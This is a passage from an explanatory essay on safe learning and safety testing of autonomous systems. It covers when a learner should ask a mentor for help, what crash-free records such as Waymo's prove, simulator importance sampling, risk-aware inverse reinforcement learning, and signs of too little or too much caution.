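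The positive result requires the mentor's behaviour to follow a learnable pattern. A common measure of learnability is the *VC dimension* of the set of policies the mentor might have. This is the largest number of situations in which the set allows every combination of two actions. If the mentor always keeps left up to some point and then keeps right, the VC dimension is 1. The patternless path has a VC dimension of 10,000, and longer runs can require larger ones.

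If the VC dimension is finite and situations don't cluster too heavily in a few places, a learner can reduce both its total regret and the rate at which it asks questions towards zero. Without the limit on clustering, the proof needs a stricter condition called finite *Littlestone dimension*. In either case, the learner must know the set of possible policies in advance.

### When to ask, on a line

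The algorithm learns a default rule from the mentor's answers and uses it to propose an action. If the mentor has given that action as an answer in a nearby situation, the algorithm takes it. Otherwise it asks the mentor. It also asks at random from time to time to improve the default rule.

Suppose a robot works on a 100-metre path where the mentor keeps left before the 60-metre mark and right from there on. By default, the robot copies the nearest answer (the published algorithm uses a more elaborate default), and it asks the mentor if the nearest matching answer is more than 5 metres away.

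| Position | Proposed action | Nearest answer with that action | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 m | left (a guess) | none | asks, and the mentor goes left |
| 23 m | left | 3 m away | goes left |
| 70 m | left | 50 m away | asks, and the mentor goes right |
| 67 m | right | 3 m away | goes right |
| 57 m | right | 13 m away | asks, and the mentor goes left |
| 61 m | left | 4 m away | goes left, wrongly |

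The last choice is a mistake, but if K is 1 in 100,000 per metre, using an answer from 4 metres away adds at most a 4 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe. The distance check limits the risk added by each mistake in this way, and mistakes are infrequent because of the default rule.

The distance check also eventually stops prompting questions. Each time it prompts one and the proposal turns out to be right, the position is more than 5 metres from every earlier answer with the same action. A 100-metre path has room for only 20 such positions per action. A square field with sides that long has room for several hundred, and each further dimension multiplies the number by about 20. Wrong proposals and random questions add to these totals.

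### When a mistake cannot be undone

A delivery robot has to deliver parcels as well as avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to tasks where the learner should also earn reward, some mistakes are permanent, and nobody resets the world afterwards.

Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two unknown actions, one leading to high reward forever ("Heaven") and the other to low reward forever ("Hell"). A learner that can't ask has no way to choose. Some earlier theory avoids the problem by comparing the learner with a good policy only in the states the learner reaches. A learner stuck in Hell then looks fine, because every action there is equally bad. They instead start the mentor and the learner in the same state, let each follow their own route, and compare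 total rewards.

Their main theorem shows that the shortfall in reward and the number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps T. For states described by n numbers, the growth is roughly T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The learner asks a question whenever the nearest matching answer is more than T^(−1/(n+1)) away. When states lie on a line (n = 1), the growth is roughly T^(3/4) and the threshold distance is 1/√T.

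The table applies this to a 100-metre path, with K = 1 for the path's whole length. It leaves out constant factors and logarithms, so its values show how the quantities grow but are not estimates of what a builder would measure.

| Steps | Questions | Share of steps | Distance that triggers a question | Wrong choices | Added chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 1 m | 10 | 10% |
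| 1 million | 32,000 | 3.2% | 10 cm | 32 | 3.2% |
| 100 million | 1 million | 1% | 1 cm | 100 | 1% |

A longer run contains more wrong choices but has a lower total danger, because the learner knows the run's length in advance and sets a stricter distance when it is longer. A permanent mistake can lose the reward of every remaining step, so the expected shortfall in reward is roughly the added danger in the last column times the number of steps. For a million steps, that is 32,000, or about 3% of the largest possible total.

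The theorem limits the reward for each step to between 0 and 1, which also limits L, because a disaster can lose at most 1 per remaining step. If an ordinary minute is worth 1 and the run has 10,000 steps, a fatal fall can't count for more than 10,000 ordinary minutes. A builder who thinks L is a million has to value an ordinary minute at no more than 0.01 to stay within the limit.

### What the guarantee assumes

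The guarantee compares the learner only with its mentor. A mentor with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster per step has a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps without one, and a learner that does equally well has no regret. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes systems should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such person exists, it may be better not to build the system.

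The mentor also has to be available before the learner acts, which may be impossible in an emergency like the burning hut. The form of the question probably matters too, because the mentor in the theory demonstrates what to do, which takes more thought than approving a proposed action. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and a mentor who approves actions without thinking would pass that carelessness on to the learner.

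Local generalization is weakest where danger rises steeply over a short distance. Suppose the mentor walks straight ahead on a plank bridge, where doing the same 10 centimetres to the side would mean falling off. The danger rises from almost 0 to almost 1 over those 10 centimetres, so K is about 10 per metre. To keep the added danger below 1 in 1,000 for each borrowed answer, the learner would have to ask whenever the nearest matching answer was more than a tenth of a millimetre away. Plaut and colleagues discuss a milder example, in which a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray carries a much higher cancer risk than a 3 mm one. They say that a better description of the situation would place the two spots far apart. That is true, but writing such a description requires knowing about the threshold.

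A learner also has to notice that a situation is new. If the robot records only its position, the distance between a wet morning on the path and a dry one is zero, so the robot won't ask. The theory assumes that distances are measured perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to detecting unfamiliar inputs perfectly, something nobody has achieved. Recording more detail makes new situations easier to notice but increases the number of questions. With ten numbers per state instead of one, a million steps would need about 530,000 questions instead of 32,000, again leaving out constants.

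Within these limits, a learner that asks for help doesn't need to estimate L, because it relies on the mentor's caution one action at a time. The designer chooses the mentor and decides which situations count as similar.

### What people say and what they would do

When asked about disasters, people often give similar answers for risks of very different sizes, which is mostly not a problem with questions about ordinary delays. Suppose a walker says that removing a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal fall is worth 10 minutes, and that removing a 1 in 100 chance is worth 12. The first answer implies that L is 10,000 and the second that it is 1,200. The walker may have named times that sounded reasonable. Asking about only one size of risk would have hidden the inconsistency.

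Wording can also change the answer. "One walker in 1,000 dies here" and "99.9% of walkers arrive safely" describe the same path, but the first may make people more cautious. Similarly, if the contractors' instructions had specified one rating near the edge and a lower one for a fall, the same people watching the same clips would have produced a different reward. A builder can show each wording to a different group and treat the gap between the groups' answers as part of the uncertainty in L.

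Saying that a risk is unacceptable also takes no effort, whereas a detour takes time. A walker may say that no saving of time justifies a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, then accept exactly that risk by leaving the spikes at home on a dry morning. The walker's habits don't settle whether to take the storm ledge, but a robot that followed the walker's statement would stay off it. I would accept the statement as a reason for caution, because if it is wrong, the robot loses 2 minutes. If the walker had instead called the ledge perfectly safe, I would want better evidence before sending a robot across.

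## Testing whether the caution is enough

A builder still has to test whether the finished system is careful enough. Running it without a disaster doesn't show that it is, because a system that isn't careful enough may also get through the test without one.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a robot walks the cliff path n times without falling. If each walk has a chance p of a fall, the chance of no falls in n walks is (1 − p)^n. This is 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. The 3/N rule in earlier sections comes from this calculation. After 1,000 walks without a fall, we can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 0.3%.

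How reassuring that is depends on L. The robot needs about 3L clean walks to show that the expected loss is below one minute per walk. That is 60,000 walks if L is 20,000 minutes, and 3 million if L is a million minutes, which would take about 8,000 years at one walk a day.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and that future conditions resemble the test conditions. A thousand robots running the same software in the same fog provide much less evidence than a thousand independent trials. Accident-free walks in summer provide almost no evidence about safety on ice.

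Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, Americans had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. The equivalent distance is 3.9 million miles for injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

These are minimum distances because they assume a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting a death rate 20% below the human rate. Detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

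The distance that must be driven without a death also grows as human drivers get safer. At the rate NHTSA estimated for the first half of 2026 (1.02 deaths per 100 million miles), it rises to 294 million miles.

Few builders start from total ignorance, though. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, a researcher who revisited the problem argues for judging test driving by how much it adds to the confidence people could justify beforehand. Suppose a car is either good, with one fatal crash per billion miles, or bad, with one per 10 million. After 30 million miles without a fatal crash, someone who was 90% sure that the car was good can be 99% sure, while someone who was only 10% sure can be 68% sure. A builder therefore has to justify the starting figure as well as report the mileage.

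### What robotaxi records establish

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. In three of its cities, its cars had no crashes that caused serious injury or death. The table applies the 3/n rule to each city, with rates per million miles.

| City | Miles, in millions | Serious crashes expected of average drivers | Upper limit on Waymo's rate | Average drivers' rate |
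| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes there than average drivers, but the Atlanta record doesn't rule out their having more in that city. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes an earlier company statement that a typical driver would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over Waymo's miles in Atlanta, while Waymo had none. A typical driver would also have had a 30% chance of having none over those miles. Having no serious crashes shows an improvement on average drivers only over a distance in which they would have had about three.

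The evidence on serious injuries is much better for all cities together. Waymo's figures imply about 3 serious crashes where average drivers would have had 58. Allowing for luck, Waymo's true rate is probably at most 13% of the average drivers' rate. For crashes with any injury, the figures imply about 183 for Waymo and 1,024 for average drivers.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group independent of Waymo, found a similar reduction. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), it reported that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024.

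Minor crashes are harder to compare. Companies have had to report even trivial contacts, whereas people leave about half of all crashes unreported. IIHS researchers therefore read several companies' reports and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the 736 crashes to the police. On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, though 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. This result depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes people would report.

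Where the cars drive also complicates the comparison with human drivers. Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety study* that half of Waymo's crashes in the study happened on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The human average also includes drunk and tired drivers, so beating it doesn't show that a car is safer than an attentive person.

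Waymo acknowledges that its cars haven't driven enough miles to show how their rate of fatal crashes compares with that of human drivers. In September 2025, a motorcyclist died after hitting the back of a Waymo car, falling, and being struck by another vehicle, according to tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*.

Suppose that was the only fatal crash in 271.3 million miles. With one event, the upper limit is about 4.7/n instead of 3/n, which gives 1.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The national average, counted by vehicles involved, is also about 1.7, so even this favourable count wouldn't show an improvement. The national average also includes motorways and country roads, so it isn't the right comparison for city streets.

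Waymo also pools the miles from all versions of its software. If an update changes how the cars respond to danger, the older miles are weaker evidence about the new version. Waymo's cars now drive more than 4 million miles a week. At 4 million a week, driving 294 million miles would take about 17 months.

### Counting near misses

Near misses are much more common than crashes, so testers can measure their rate in a shorter test. Suppose a car comes within a second of a collision 20 times per million miles. If 1 in 1,000 such moments ends in a crash for human drivers, the estimate for the car is one crash per 50 million miles.

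This estimate assumes that near misses turn into crashes equally often for the car and for people. If the car brakes very precisely, it may pass close to other vehicles with little danger, and the estimate will be too high. A car that can't detect pedestrians in dark clothing is a worse problem, because it doesn't brake for them at all and so may have few near misses before it hits someone.

A builder can extrapolate from the car's own near misses instead of using the human ratio. Suppose the car comes within 2 seconds of a collision 1,000 times per million miles, within 1.5 seconds 100 times, and within 1 second 10 times. Each half-second cuts the count by a factor of ten, so the trend predicts 0.1 actual collisions per million miles. This method also assumes that the trend continues to the point of contact. It won't if most crashes have a cause, such as a sensor failure, that most near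 misses don't.

### Making danger common in a simulator

A simulator can present a dangerous situation far more often than it really occurs, and the builder can correct for this afterwards. Suppose the car ahead brakes violently on 1 trip in 10,000, and the system crashes in 1 of every 100 such cases. This hazard then causes a crash on one trip in a million, so an ordinary simulation would need about 50 million trips to produce 50 crashes.

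Now let the car ahead brake violently on half of the simulated trips. Ten thousand trips will contain about 5,000 cases of violent braking and 50 crashes. Each of these crashes gets a weight equal to the real frequency of the hazard divided by its simulated frequency:

(1/10,000) / (1/2) = 1/5,000.

The estimated crash rate is 50 × (1/5,000) / 10,000, or one in a million, which is correct. The simulation needed only a five-thousandth of the trips.

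The correction is accurate only if it uses the right real-world frequency of violent braking. If violent braking actually occurs on 1 trip in 1,000, the crash rate is ten times the estimate. The error can be larger for the other half of the simulation, the 5,000 ordinary trips. Even if none of them ends in a crash, the 3/n rule shows only that fewer than about 1 ordinary trip in 1,700 does, a limit about 600 times the estimate for violent braking. The method therefore estimates the risk precisely for a hazard someone thought to include, but sets only a very weak limit on the risk from everything else.

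Replaying real crashes has a similar weakness, because human crashes don't include mistakes that only a machine would make. Waymo still got encouraging results when it reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of one of them. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% of the crashes when it replaced the other driver.

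### Starting from a measured mistake

A recovery curve shows how often a system returns to safety from different starting errors. For the driving test that Kieto proposed, it would show how often the car returned from each distance off the lane centre and each angle. To turn the curve into a failure rate, the builder also needs to know how often the car gets into each position. If it strays 2 metres off-centre once in 10,000 miles and fails to return from there 5% of the time, that position leads to one failure per 200,000 miles.

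This test assumes that placing a car 2 metres off-centre is the same as letting it drift there. A drifting car may still be moving sideways, and whatever caused the drift, such as ice or a dirty camera, may still be present. Kieto's network also receives the last quarter of a second of sensor data. After a reset, the software fills this history by repeating the first frame, so the history shows no drift. A builder can check the assumption by comparing some placed starts with real drifts of the same size.

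### Testing dependence on the unknown loss

None of these tests shows whether the system gives a disaster the right weight. For that, a builder can calculate how badly its policy would do under the other rewards that fit the demonstrations. Brown and Niekum published such a method in 2018, and Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain it and extend it:

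1. Sample many reward functions, drawing each in proportion to how plausible the demonstrations make it. The calculation uses the same model of noisy choice as before, in which people make bad mistakes less often than mild ones.
2. For each sampled reward function, calculate the policy's shortfall, which is the best possible total reward minus the policy's own.
3. Sort the shortfalls and report a high percentile, such as the 95th, with a margin for the limited number of samples.

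The 2019 extension calculates this percentile separately for each starting state. The learner asks the demonstrator what to do in the state with the highest figure, updates its policy and repeats until every figure is below a chosen threshold. In a simple highway simulator, where the researchers themselves drove, the learner asked about rarer situations as it received more demonstrations.

Suppose L is the only unknown on the cliff path. One policy uses the storm ledge, which saves 2 minutes but adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fall. The other policy stays on the usual path. The table gives each policy's shortfall in minutes per walk.

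| L | Uses the ledge | Stays on the path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,500 | 0 | 1.75 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 1 |
| 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 3 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 98 | 0 |

The better choice changes at L = 20,000, and a builder should report this value along with the worst shortfalls. If L is between 2,500 and 50,000, the worst shortfalls are 3 minutes for the ledge and 1.75 minutes for the path. If L could be as high as a million, the ledge's worst shortfall rises to 98 minutes, while the path's stays at 1.75. Staying on the path cannot lose more than 2 minutes, however wrong the builder is about L.

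A percentile can miss this difference. Suppose 96% of the sampled reward functions have L = 10,000 and 4% have L = 1,000,000. The 95th percentile of the ledge's shortfall is zero, because all the bad cases fall in the worst 4%. The average over the worst 5% of samples includes those cases and is about 78 minutes, so it is a better figure to report when a disaster is possible.

The samples may also leave out the bad cases. Records of careful walking look almost the same whether L is small or large, so how often the sampler draws large losses depends mostly on the range of rewards the designer initially allowed. If that range stops at L = 1,000, the ledge is the better choice in every sample, and the test shows no shortfall. Repeating the test with a much wider range would reveal the problem.

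A large neural network may contain no number for L, but a builder can infer one from its behaviour. If a robot takes a 2-minute shortcut when the simulated chance of a fall is 1 in 10,000 but refuses it at 1 in 5,000, it is acting as if L were between 10,000 and 20,000. If it also crosses wet turf with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fall to save 2 minutes, that choice implies an L of at most 2,000, and no single value fits both choices. The robot may be avoiding the shortcut only because the route is unfamiliar, in which case a few recordings of people using it could remove the caution.

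### Signs of too little caution

A policy may be safe only in places that resemble its training data, as the cloned robot was in Wang and colleagues' 2026 experiment, so a builder should also test it in unfamiliar places.

Another sign is that the system doesn't slow down when an accident would be worse. A builder can simulate a robot walking a path beside a low kerb and then beside a 40-metre drop, keeping the path's width and the chance of a slip the same. If the robot walks at the same speed in both, its caution doesn't depend on how bad a fall would be.

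In the flood that led to Waymo's 2026 recall, the car slowed down for the water but still drove in, so its caution was clearly not enough. Caution may also have been insufficient at freeway construction sites. In May 2026, Waymo paused freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handled them. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, NHTSA's data contained no Waymo incidents related to freeway construction in Phoenix, so a builder who waited for such incidents there would have had no reason to act.

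### Signs of too much caution

An overcautious system stalls, turns back or repeatedly requests help. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had gone out, and some blocked traffic. The company said that its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm. The power cut caused so many requests at once that replies were delayed.

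A system's average rate of requests for help is a poor guide to how many people it needs to answer them. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour, and each request takes a minute to answer. Seventeen people can handle the requests if they are spread evenly. If a power cut makes every car ask every two minutes, the system needs 500 people.

Crash statistics mostly miss the harm from such stops. Waymo counts a crash in its comparison only if something touches the Waymo car. It would not count a collision between two other drivers swerving around the car, or an ambulance stuck behind it. A builder should also record how long the system blocks other people, how often it asks for help and how many trips it abandons.

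Testing a system on matched pairs of situations, one safe and one dangerous, can reveal both kinds of error. For a car, one pair could be a shallow puddle and a flooded road that look similar from a distance. A car that drives through both isn't cautious enough, and one that stops at both is too cautious. If the car can't tell them apart, changing the crash penalty will only replace one mistake with the other, so it needs a better way to measure the water's depth.
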